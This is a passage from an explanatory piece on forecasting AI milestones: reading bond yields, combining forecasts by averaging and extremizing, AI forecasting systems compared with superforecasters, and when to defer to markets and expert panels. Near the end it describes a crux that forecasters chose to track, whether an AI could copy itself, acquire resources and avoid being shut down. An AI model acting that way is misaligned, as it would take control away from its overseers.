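The shares of AI companies seem a more natural place to look, but they are harder to interpret. A share is worth its future dividends, discounted at the interest rate. Ignoring risk, if dividends start at D a year and grow at rate g for ever, the price is

D ÷ (r − g).

Faster growth raises dividends, but it also raises r. With ρ = 1%, no extinction risk and θ = 1, the two effects cancel, and the price stays at 100 times dividends whatever growth investors expect. With θ = 2, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% cuts the price from 33 times dividends to 9. A risk of extinction lowers share prices too, so an investor who became certain that superintelligence was near might want to pay either more or less for the stock market as a whole.

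A single company's share price also depends on how much of AI's value the company can keep. A capable model may earn its developer very little if three competitors sell something equally good. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear response around the 30 releases in either the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, or the shares of Nvidia, which makes chips for several of the main laboratories.

AI shares fell sharply in November 2026, the same month the AI Futures forecasters moved their date for a superhuman AI researcher forward to 2027. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *AI抛售风暴之下* (2026) that the sell-off had made investors reconsider how fast computing capacity would expand, given rising financing costs. Companies that can't raise money will build fewer data centres, which matters to a forecaster whose model depends on growth in computing power. But this is evidence about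 one input to the forecast and doesn't show that investors had become less impressed by what AI can do.

### What a forecaster can infer

Bond yields are evidence about whether AI will transform or destroy the economy before the bond matures. They can't help forecast when AI will reach a benchmark score or when a product will be released, because either could happen without changing anyone's expected income. To use yields to forecast AGI, a forecaster first has to estimate how likely AGI is to have such drastic effects before the bond matures.

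Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years and, if it does, an 80% chance that extinction or extreme abundance follows before the ten years are up. Money then has a 40% chance of becoming worthless, which should add about 5.1 percentage points to the 10-year real interest rate. The rate is only 2.91%, so without AI it would have to be about −2.2%, which is hard to believe. The forecaster has to conclude that most investors disagree or that the simple theory fails, for instance because the gains will go to a few people.

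If the forecaster instead expects the economy to take longer to change, and puts the second probability at 20%, the chance that money will be worthless within ten years is 10%. That adds only 1.1 points, leaving a rate of 1.8% without AI, close to the actual rate in late 2025. Their AGI date hasn't changed, but it no longer conflicts with the bond market.

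## How should several forecasts be combined?

A forecaster may have a contract price, a panel's median, a simulation's output and several published guesses for the same milestone. Combining them is usually more accurate than relying on one. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for example, the median forecast was clearly more accurate than the typical participant's. But different ways of combining the same forecasts can give very different answers.

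### Three kinds of average

Suppose five people estimate the probability that a milestone arrives by the end of 2028, and their answers are 0.1%, 20%, 30%, 35% and 40%. The mean is about 25%, and the median, the middle answer, is 30%.

The geometric mean of odds takes more steps: converting each probability p to odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiplying the five odds together, taking the fifth root, and converting the result back to a probability. Averaging the log odds and converting that average back to a probability gives the same result.

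| Forecast | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | −6.907 |
| 20% | 0.250 | −1.386 |
| 30% | 0.429 | −0.847 |
| 35% | 0.538 | −0.619 |
| 40% | 0.667 | −0.405 |
| Average | | −2.033 |

Log odds of −2.033 correspond to odds of 0.131 and a probability of 11.6%, less than half the mean. Nearly all of that gap comes from the 0.1% forecast. Without that forecast, all three methods give between 30% and 33%. If it had been 1%, the geometric mean of odds would be 17.2%, while the mean would barely change and the median wouldn't change.

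The choice of method therefore depends on what the forecaster makes of the 0.1%. If it might be a typing error or an answer to a different question, the median is safest because it ignores how extreme an outlier is. If the person has good evidence for 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100, the geometric mean of odds uses that information, while the other two methods mostly discard it. However, a single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean 0% whatever everyone else thinks, so people who use it often cap the inputs, for instance at 1% and 99%.

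The mean is the right way to combine forecasts when exactly one source is correct and each is equally likely to be that one. If the five numbers came from five rival models of AI progress that met this condition, the probability of the milestone would be their mean, 25%.

Random errors also pull the mean towards 50%. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give this as one of the two reasons for adjusting the mean. Suppose the right answer is 95%, and two people miss it by the same amount of log odds in opposite directions. One says 81% and the other 98.8%, so the mean is only 90%, because there is more room for error below 95% than above it. The median avoids this problem, and the average of the log odds arguably does too.

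### Pushing the average away from 50%

The other reason is that forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two people both start at 50%. One learns of a strong test result, and the other learns that a laboratory has secured a lot of computing power. Each fact is three times as likely if the milestone will arrive on time as if it won't, so each person's odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. Any average of the two forecasts is also 75%. But someone who knew both facts would have odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, assuming the facts are independent. Each forecast is too close to 50% because it leaves out the other person's evidence, and averaging the forecasts doesn't correct this.

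Extremizing corrects for this by multiplying the average log odds by a factor a greater than 1:

combined log odds = a × average log odds.

If m is the geometric mean of odds expressed as a probability, this is the same as

combined probability = m^a ÷ (m^a + (1 − m)^a).

In the example, a = 2 turns 75% into 90%. If n forecasters had completely separate evidence of equal strength, the right factor would be n.

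Extremizing has a good record on geopolitical questions, where a 2014 study by Ville Satopää and colleagues found that it improved the combined forecasts, according to the forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*. The post is more doubtful about the method in general, because the analyst has to choose one more number, the extremizing factor. A factor that worked well on past elections and wars may not suit questions about AI. The 2014 version of *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* gives mild theoretical support for extremizing, proving within its model that a small push away from 50% is more likely to help than to hurt.

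The formula also assumes that people with no evidence would say 50%. For most AI milestones with a near deadline, they would start much lower. Suppose the base rate is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and the two forecasters again have separate evidence worth a factor of 3 each. Both now say 25%, and the right combined answer is 50%. The formula with a = 2 gives 10%, as if neither of them had learned anything. The fix is to push away from the starting point instead:

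combined log odds = prior + a × (average log odds − prior),

where the prior is the log odds of the base rate. With a = 2 this gives 50%.

Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden studied a version of this rule in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021). They average the probabilities themselves, then move the result away from the prior by a constant factor. Neyman writes in his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), that they wanted a rule that performs well even if an adversary decides what each expert knows. Their results assume, roughly, that each extra expert's information is worth less than the last one's. Under that assumption, averaging does substantially better than trusting an expert picked at random, and averaging followed by extremizing has a better guarantee than any rule that doesn't use the prior.

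If five experts with different evidence each give AGI a 20% chance of arriving next year, and the base rate is a few per cent, the combined forecast should be above 20%. Extremizing away from 50% would instead push it below 20%.

### When everyone has read the same report

Extremizing makes the combined forecast worse when forecasters share their evidence. If five people start at 50%, read the same METR report and each move to 75%, the combined forecast should still be 75%, because they all updated on the same evidence. Extremizing with a = 5 would give 99.6%. If 75% is right, that raises the expected Brier score from 0.188 to 0.248, about as bad as forecasting 50%, and lowers the expected log score from −0.56 to −1.38.

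Most cases are somewhere in between. Suppose a share s of each person's shift in log odds comes from evidence that all n of them have, and the rest comes from evidence that only they have. The shared part should count once and the private parts should add up, so

a = s + n × (1 − s).

| Share of evidence in common | Factor for five forecasters | Combined forecast if all five say 75% (prior 50%) |
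|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 99.6% |
| 50% | 3 | 96% |
| 80% | 1.8 | 88% |
| All | 1 | 75% |

But nobody knows s. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) presents a statistical model in which the best amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that the average forecast of a team working closely together needs little extremizing, while the average of forecasts from widely different sources needs a lot.

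Public AI forecasters resemble the close team because they rely heavily on METR's measurements, read and cite each other, and sometimes adopt other people's estimates, as Kokotajlo did for coding uplift. A factor near 1 is therefore a sensible default for their forecasts. A higher factor is easier to justify when the group includes people with unusual information, such as a chip supplier or somebody who runs a large software team.

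A factor below 1 can also be right. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) calls this anti-extremizing and examines when it is appropriate. It would be appropriate, for example, when forecasters share the same evidence and all overreact to it, since averaging their forecasts doesn't reduce a shared overreaction.

### Combining whole timelines

A timeline forecast is a curve showing the probability that a milestone will arrive by each date. You can average several of these curves in two natural ways. You can pick a date and average the probabilities forecasters give for arrival by then, or pick a percentile and average the dates they give for it.

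Suppose Faye and Gus make forecasts at the start of 2027. Faye's median is the start of 2029 and Gus's is the start of 2045. To keep the arithmetic simple, both assume a constant yearly chance of arrival, so the probability of arrival within t years is

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t ÷ m),

where m is the median wait, 2 years for Faye and 18 for Gus.

| | Faye | Gus | Averaging probabilities | Averaging dates |
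|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability by the start of 2031 | 75% | 14% | 45% | 24% |
| Year of 25% chance | 2027 | 2034 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Year of 50% chance | 2029 | 2045 | 2032 | 2037 |
| Year of 75% chance | 2031 | 2063 | 2045 | 2047 |
| Year of 90% chance | 2033 | 2086 | 2068 | 2060 |

The medians of the two combined forecasts are five years apart, and their probabilities by the start of 2031 differ by almost a factor of two. Averaging probabilities gives a curve that rises quickly, because Faye may be right, and then has a long tail, because Gus may be right. Averaging dates gives a compromise forecast with a median of 2037.

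That compromise makes sense if Faye and Gus use the same method and differ only because of noise in their inputs, such as different estimates of the same doubling time. But people whose medians are 16 years apart usually disagree about how AI progress works. One of them is probably much closer to the truth than the other, which is a reason to average probabilities.

Averaging two forecasters' probabilities also gives every year at least half the probability that the better forecaster gave it, so the average's log score can be at most ln 2, or 0.69, worse than theirs. Faye gave the milestone a 20.7% chance of arriving during 2028. Averaging probabilities gives that year 12.2%, while averaging dates gives it only 6.2%. Averaging dates also fails if a forecaster thinks the milestone may never arrive. If Gus gave "never" a 20% chance, there would be no date by which he thought the milestone was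 90% likely to have arrived, so he would have no 90% date to average with Faye's.

Metaculus merges users' curves by averaging their probabilities. LEAP reports the median panelist's date for each percentile, which is closer to averaging dates. Metaculus's curve would therefore tend to be wider than LEAP's even if the same people answered both.

### Markets against polls

A prediction market also combines forecasts, through trading. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested whether a market combines them better than a formula does, as part of the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons, either by trading in a prediction market or by stating probabilities in a prediction poll, alone or in teams. They ranked traders by earnings and poll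 participants by Brier score.

Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. But team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then recalibrated the result, mostly by extremizing it. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions, and most AI milestone questions are long-running.

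The result favours well-run polls, not polls in general. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues attribute the project's success to five things: finding talented people, training them in probability, putting them in teams, grouping the best into elite teams, and developing new aggregation algorithms. A forecaster who applies the same algorithms to five strangers' blog posts shouldn't expect the same gain. Track records on AI questions are also short, so one burst of progress can make someone who habitually predicts fast progress look skilled.

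Weighting by recency has side effects, which are easiest to see on Metaculus after big news. The site numbers each user's latest forecast from 1 (oldest) to N (newest) and weights forecast n in proportion to e^√n. With 100 forecasters, the 13 newest forecasts have just over half of the total weight.

Suppose all 100 forecasters give a milestone a 30% chance, and then a new model justifies 60%. On a yes-or-no question, the published median stays at 30% while the first 12 forecasters update, then jumps to 60% when the 13th does. On a date question, the merged curve moves gradually and is about 43% of the way to its new position after ten updates.

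Those first dozen people aren't a random sample, because the people most impressed by a launch are likely to return first and raise their forecasts. The published number can therefore move too far in the first few days. On a quiet question it moves too little, because the weights depend on the order of the forecasts and not on their age. If nobody returns, forecasts from last spring keep all their weight. It helps to check how many people have updated since the news before assuming that the Metaculus number reflects it.

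### AI forecasters as another source

Most AI milestones have neither a market nor a poll, but a forecaster can now ask an AI system about any of them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial on a question with no market, whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance, in five minutes and for $8. Preseen's competing system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000.

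The agreement between these forecasts isn't evidence that they are accurate, and nobody can score them until 2040. Questions that resolve sooner provide better evidence of accuracy.

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and polls, and a program generates the other half from data series such as share prices. In late 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters still outperformed the best model, GPT-4.5. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the start-up Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above superforecasters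 on market questions.

The test of equal accuracy with the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi and about 0.15 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The data can't distinguish these systems from the superforecasters, which is weaker evidence than showing that they are equally accurate. The institute claims only that parity is likely.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast*. The human scores come from a single round in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated. AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute statistically adjusts for question difficulty to compare their scores with the human ones. The institute accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment has a commercial interest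 in the answer, but its point about teamwork fits the 2017 experiment, where the polls that beat the market were team polls. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that some superforecasters also worried that if enough systems take the test, one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

A more serious problem for milestones without markets is that ForecastBench shows participants the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, calculated that submitting that price unchanged would score 70.9 on the benchmark's scale. According to Epoch AI, 50 on that scale is an uninformed guess and 100 is perfect. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after a correction for testing so many, though Cassi and the superforecasters came close.

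ForecastBench also runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the market price. They scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, so almost all of their useful information came from the price. These models lack the search tools that the leading systems use, and nobody has published the same comparison for those systems. Still, parity on questions with a market price is weak evidence of parity on questions without one.

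Metaculus's tournaments are a better test because the bots can't see the forecasts of the ten professionals they compete against. As of May 2026, the professionals had won every published comparison, usually by a wide margin. The score for each question is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability), where both probabilities are for the actual outcome. The average score in the second quarter of 2025 was −20.0, so the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did.

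That lead has almost disappeared. The score rose to −1.25 in early 2026 (Wilson, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, September 2026) and to −0.26 in the summer season (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, December 1, 2026). A gap that small could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

The same results support weighting forecasters by past accuracy. The score of −0.26 came from a team of the ten best bots, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Adding weaker bots made the team much worse, even though Metaculus combines forecasts on yes-or-no questions by taking the median, which should resist a few bad answers.

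Bots also do well in open competitions such as the Metaculus Cup, and one man in Texas built the September 2026 winner in under 150 hours. But as Hindustan Times points out, the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best, and the contest covers only four months.

AI systems may be worse at forecasting AI than at forecasting other things. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* argues that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, which the article counts as a miss. Some experts reply that these misses are correlated and may amount to one mistake. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute say that telling a system to assume fast progress doesn't fix the problem, because the system raises its estimates on every AI question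 without working out what fast progress would imply.

Several AI systems also shouldn't count as several independent forecasters. Suppose a colleague gives a milestone a 40% chance and three systems give 10%, 11% and 12%. The geometric mean of odds for all four is 16%. But the systems probably run on similar language models and read the same web pages. It is therefore better to average the three systems' forecasts first, which gives 11%, and then combine that with the colleague's 40% to get 22%.

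## Should a forecaster move towards a market or expert panel that disagrees?

Someone combining other people's forecasts can treat them all alike, but this is harder when one of the forecasts is their own, because they know the reasons for it and often don't know the reasons for the others. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and then finds a market at 30%. The 60% is their independent forecast, made before looking at anyone else's. Their final forecast is the one they hold after considering the market's. Philosophers, economists and forecasters disagree about when the final forecast should differ from the independent one.

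### Arguments for moving

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people who start from the same probabilities can't knowingly end up with different ones if both respond correctly to what they learn. They may not need to discuss their evidence to agree.

Suppose Hana and Ivan both start at 20%, or odds of 0.25, for a milestone by the end of 2028. Hana sees a test result that multiplies her odds by 4, raising her probability to 50%. Ivan hears that a laboratory has lost its financing, which halves his odds and lowers his probability to 11%. They then tell each other only their new probabilities. Each knows the other started at 20%, so Hana can work out that Ivan's odds halved, and Ivan can work out that hers were multiplied by 4. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, both should now have odds of 0.25 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is a probability of 33%.

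The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted by Econlib, draw the general lesson that a person's opinion summarises everything they know. But Aumann's theorem relies on strong assumptions: the two people must start from the same probabilities, update by the rules of probability and never learn anything false. Each must also know all this about the other, as well as the other's final probability, know that the other knows it, and so on without end. If any of these assumptions fails, they may keep disagreeing without either making a mistake.

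A forecaster looking at Metaculus can't reconstruct anyone's evidence the way Hana did, because hundreds of users started with different beliefs and the site shows only their combined forecast. But a sensible person's probability is still some evidence of what they know, even if nobody can work out exactly what that is.

Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey applied similar reasoning to markets in 1982. They assumed that traders start with the same beliefs, don't enjoy risk, and trade only because of information, not to hedge or for fun. They also assumed that how each trader gets information is common knowledge. Under these conditions, nobody can profit from private information, because offering to trade reveals it.

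Suppose a forecaster believes a milestone has a 30% chance, and a stranger offers to sell them a "Yes" contract for 20 cents. Suppose also that half of potential sellers know nothing about the outcome and would sell anyway, while the other half know the outcome and sell only if the milestone won't arrive. The offer is then twice as likely if the milestone won't arrive as if it will. This lowers the forecaster's probability from 30% to about 18%, which makes the contract slightly too expensive at 20 cents.

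People do trade AGI contracts, so at least one of the no-trade theorem's assumptions must fail in that market. Some traders are presumably betting for fun, and others are overconfident. Traders are also much more likely to have inside information about a product launch than about the arrival of AGI, so the theorem is a serious reason for caution when betting on next week's release, but a much weaker one when betting on AGI.

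Philosophers usually consider a simpler case, in which two people disagree despite having the same evidence and being equally good at judging it. In David Christensen's example, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. Neither has any reason to think the other made the mistake, so both should lose confidence and take the two answers equally seriously, a position known as the equal-weight view.

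In 2007, Adam Elga defended the equal weight view, which says you should give the opinion of an equally good forecaster as much weight as your own. Suppose two such forecasters each favour their own answer whenever they disagree. After a hundred disagreements, each would conclude that they had usually been right and must be the better forecaster, although nobody had checked any of the answers. Elga's rule is to trust the other person as much as you would have before you knew their answer, if you had known only that the two of you would disagree.

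He accepts that the rule has an awkward exception. People on opposite sides of the abortion debate disagree about so many related questions that neither regards the other as equally reliable, so the rule doesn't require them to give each other's views equal weight. The same exception applies to some disputes about AI.

Gregory Lewis went further in a 2017 essay, *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty*. He argues that people should give their own view no extra weight for being theirs, and should treat it as an outsider would, as one opinion among those of everyone who has thought about the question. He also distinguishes what seems true to a person on their own reasoning from what they believe all things considered. The first corresponds closely to the independent forecast and the second to the final forecast.

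### Arguments for staying put

Suppose the published evidence supports a probability of 20%. Jo reads it correctly and says 20%, while Kim misreads it and says 80%. On the equal-weight view, both should move to 50%, whatever the evidence supports. The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that the original evidence still counts alongside the two opinions, so Jo has good reason to end up nearer to 20% than to 80%.

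Kelly's view is hard to apply because Kim also believes she has read the evidence correctly. It helps most when a forecaster can point to something specific that the other side missed. For example, LEAP's spring 2026 forecasts of METR's time horizons started from a record that Claude Mythos Preview soon doubled. A forecaster who knew this in mid-May could give the panel's short-run forecasts less weight without claiming to be wiser than the panelists.

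Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* recommends asking whether anyone who noticed an error would gain by correcting it. Traders in a busy stock market would, so an amateur shouldn't expect to find mispriced shares. By contrast, Yudkowsky, who isn't an economist, sided with economists who thought Japan's central bank was creating too little money. The bank's governors had little to gain personally from a better policy, and nobody outside could make money by fixing it.

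By this test, a forecaster has little reason to defer to Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027, because traders would earn so little by correcting its price. The same is true of LEAP's median date of 2050 for AGI, because no panelist will earn anything for being right about it. But weak incentives show only that an error could go uncorrected, not its direction or whether the forecaster's own number is any better. Someone who publishes a timeline on a blog may have no more to gain from accuracy than the panelists do.

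Another objection is that a crowd is useful only if its members contribute what they know. Suppose 100 people say in turn whether a milestone will arrive on time. Each has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time, and each hears the earlier answers. If the first two agree, the third is more likely to be right by copying them than by following contrary evidence, and the same is true of everyone after that. If the first two disagree, their answers cancel out and the next two are in the same position. The crowd ends up wrong about 16% of the time. If all 100 had answered from their own evidence, the majority would be wrong less than 0.01% of the time.

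Yet each person who copies is behaving sensibly, because copying makes them right 84% of the time, compared with 70% on their own evidence. The harm comes from announcing the copied answer as if it were new information. A forecaster can avoid this by publishing their independent forecast and using the one updated on other people's views to make decisions. AI forecasters don't always separate the two, so anyone who averages Kokotajlo's estimate of growth in coding uplift with those of the two researchers he deferred to counts their opinions twice.

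### Should anyone defer to Metaculus?

Samotsvety (2022) published AI forecasts from 11 of its members. Their combined forecast was a 25% probability that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend, will take over by 2100. Hadshar reports a 4% probability from Metaculus that an AI failure will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. AI could take over without killing anyone, but that difference between the two questions probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

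Eli Lifland, who compiled Samotsvety's forecasts, said he gave little weight to Metaculus on AI, mainly because the site rewards people for making shallow forecasts on many questions. He guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done as much work as reading one long report on AI risk. He also objected that Metaculus takes forecasts from anyone who opens an account, whereas Samotsvety had invited people with strong records.

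But the group had also recruited some members through friends, which Lifland said had tilted it towards effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about AI. People recruited this way may share the same mistakes. To check for this, he calculated separate results for the five members who hadn't been highly engaged in the movement before they joined.

| Question | All 11 members | The five less engaged members | Range of all answers |
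|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3% to 91.5% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10% to 70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45% to 80% |

The results differ a lot on takeover and only slightly on AGI. On the two AGI questions, the less engaged members gave a lower number for one and a higher number for the other. Any shared bias therefore seems to affect beliefs about danger more than beliefs about dates. Five people are too few to be sure, and the check can't detect a bias that all 11 acquired together, as they could have during the several weekly meetings they spent discussing the report that Lifland mentioned.

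His criticism of Metaculus is about effort and selection, and the site's results only partly support it. In an earlier tournament, Metaculus forecasters were less accurate on AI questions than on other numerical questions, but they didn't lean towards fast or slow progress overall. A forecaster could reasonably treat the Metaculus median as imprecise, but has little reason to assume its date is always too late.

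Lifland would defer first to individuals with great judgement who had spent a long time on AI risk, then to Samotsvety, and then to superforecasters, though he admitted he might be biased in favour of his own group. A forecaster who ranks sources this way can also decide who has "great judgement" partly by who already agrees with them. Elga's rule guards against this only if the forecaster ranks the sources before seeing their predictions.

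### What does an expert panel add?

Lifland gave surveys of AI experts little weight too, because he thought most experts don't consider long-range forecasting part of their job. Experts' forecasts are also open to doubt because people who expect AI to matter a great deal are more likely to make a career of it, and people whose employers sell AI have a reason to talk up its progress. But staff at a leading company may see a model months before the public does, which could outweigh these drawbacks for near-term milestones.

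LEAP's median forecast can reflect very little of that inside knowledge. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the panel had 339 experts at its launch. Of these, 76 worked in industry, and only 20 of those 76 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Even if all 20 knew something decisive, they made up only 6% of the panel, so the median would hardly change. A forecaster who wants to know what insiders expect would need to see their answers separately.

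The institute also compared the forecasts of its computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Working in industry evidently doesn't make people expect much faster progress. But this is weak evidence about the leading companies, because most of the industry group worked elsewhere. The heads of those companies were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, much earlier than the median expert.

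*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. A quarter of the experts' written explanations were longer than 100 words, compared with 47% of the superforecasters'. The experts gave these surveys more thought than most surveys get, but far less than a full timeline model requires.

They also measured how much the experts disagree. When several people each give a probability distribution,

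total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between the people's means.

Suppose one expert's forecast for a milestone centres on 2032 and another's on 2048, and each has a standard deviation of 8 years. The variance within each forecast is 64. Each mean is 8 years from the overall mean of 2040, so the variance between them is also 64. The total variance is 128, so the combined forecast has a standard deviation of 11.3 years.

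Across all LEAP questions where panelists could express uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from uncertainty within each person's forecast and 51% from disagreement between people. The panel's combined standard deviation is therefore about 1.4 times that of a typical member. The experts disagreed widely on some questions. For example, a quarter of them expected drugs discovered by AI to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than a tenth.

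A forecaster who moves towards "the experts" therefore has to choose between the panel's median and its whole range of opinion. In the example above, someone with a median of 2034 is six years earlier than the panel's median but two years from one member's forecast. The panel gives that person a good reason to widen their range of dates and a weaker reason to move their median. Most of the panelists can see the same public evidence, so they probably disagree mainly about how to interpret it. Their written explanations may be more useful than their median, because a forecaster can check whether an explanation contains anything new.

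### What happened when opponents argued

If people disagree because they have different evidence, exchanging arguments should bring them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this twice with people who disagree about AI. Both attempts were mainly about the risk of catastrophe and only secondarily about milestone dates.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts worked in teams for four months and could earn money for persuading others. Nobody could score forecasts for 2050 or 2100, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers to those questions. At the end, the median superforecaster gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a 0.38% chance, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

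In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that participants who disagreed barely changed each other's minds. They think this would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but makes more sense if people look for support for what they already believe when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. The forecasts of the people most worried about AI fit the second explanation, because they were extreme for the distant future but not for the near future. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

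The format may also have been at fault. In comments under the announcement, one participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback, and another reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes a superforecaster, Peter McCluskey, who thought 59 questions had spread the discussion too thinly. He also hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

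Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% and wondered whether the tournament obliged him to change his estimate. He wished that people who deny the moon landing would defer to experts, and it seemed hypocritical to exempt himself. But the sceptics' arguments sounded poor in McCluskey's account. Alexander lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%, still well above either group's median. He also described a compromise in which people act on the experts' view but keep their own estimate unchanged, so that others don't count the same opinion twice.

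Alexander suspected that many participants hadn't had time to absorb the case for worrying about AI. The institute tested this in its second attempt, in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. For eight weeks, 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI read background material, debated online and held one-to-one video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The catastrophe they debated was human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

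| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine superforecasters, two experts | 11 researchers who knew AI well |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| People who changed their forecast | Five up, four down, one corrected a typing error | Six down |
| Median chance of AI outperforming people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
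| Median year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth in percentage points, but by only 8% in log odds. Arguments don't account for all of this narrowing, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

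Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. Alexander's reason for discounting the sceptics also looks weaker, since these sceptics had spent a median of two working weeks on the subject and barely changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the fact that a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to people with different starting points, so both groups could have been reasoning properly.

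The participants also searched for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their views on the risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to only 21.5. Each group also found it informative to ask whether its own peers would change their minds, so participants who wouldn't defer to their opponents apparently expected to learn from people they already trusted.

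It isn't clear how much of this applies to milestone dates. The two groups already agreed almost exactly on the chance of very capable AI by 2100, so they had no disagreement on that point to resolve. The 2022 tournament also suggests that the dispute about risk is mostly separate from the one about dates. Hadshar reports a follow-up survey that asked participants to assume AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, so the experts' figure was still six times as high under the same assumption. New evidence about dates also arrives every few months, which gives people more occasions to change their minds, as the AI Futures forecasters did after METR's report on Anthropic.

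The tournament's superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and its experts expected 2030. It happened in 2025, so a compromise between the two dates would have been less accurate than the experts' own forecast.

### When should the other number count?

A forecaster has the most reason to move when the other side probably has evidence the forecaster lacks and someone gains by acting on it. A sudden jump in the price of a contract on an imminent model launch is a good example, because Milgrom and Stokey's argument applies fairly well there.

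Having newer evidence than a panel doesn't always justify ignoring the panel. LEAP's forecast of an 8-hour time horizon started from an outdated score, but if the panelists mentioned in their explanations an obstacle the forecaster hadn't considered, such as a shortage of computing power, that would still be a reason to move towards their forecast.

For AGI, most of the evidence is public and nobody will settle the question soon, so whether a forecaster should move depends mainly on whether they consider the market or panel as reliable as themselves. If they do, and can't name a fact the panel missed or a mistake it made, their only remaining reason not to move is that their own reasoning seems right to them, and the panelists can say the same about theirs. If they can name a mistake, they should work out how much correcting it would change the panel's date before dismissing the panel, because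 the correction may remove only a few years of a twenty-year gap.

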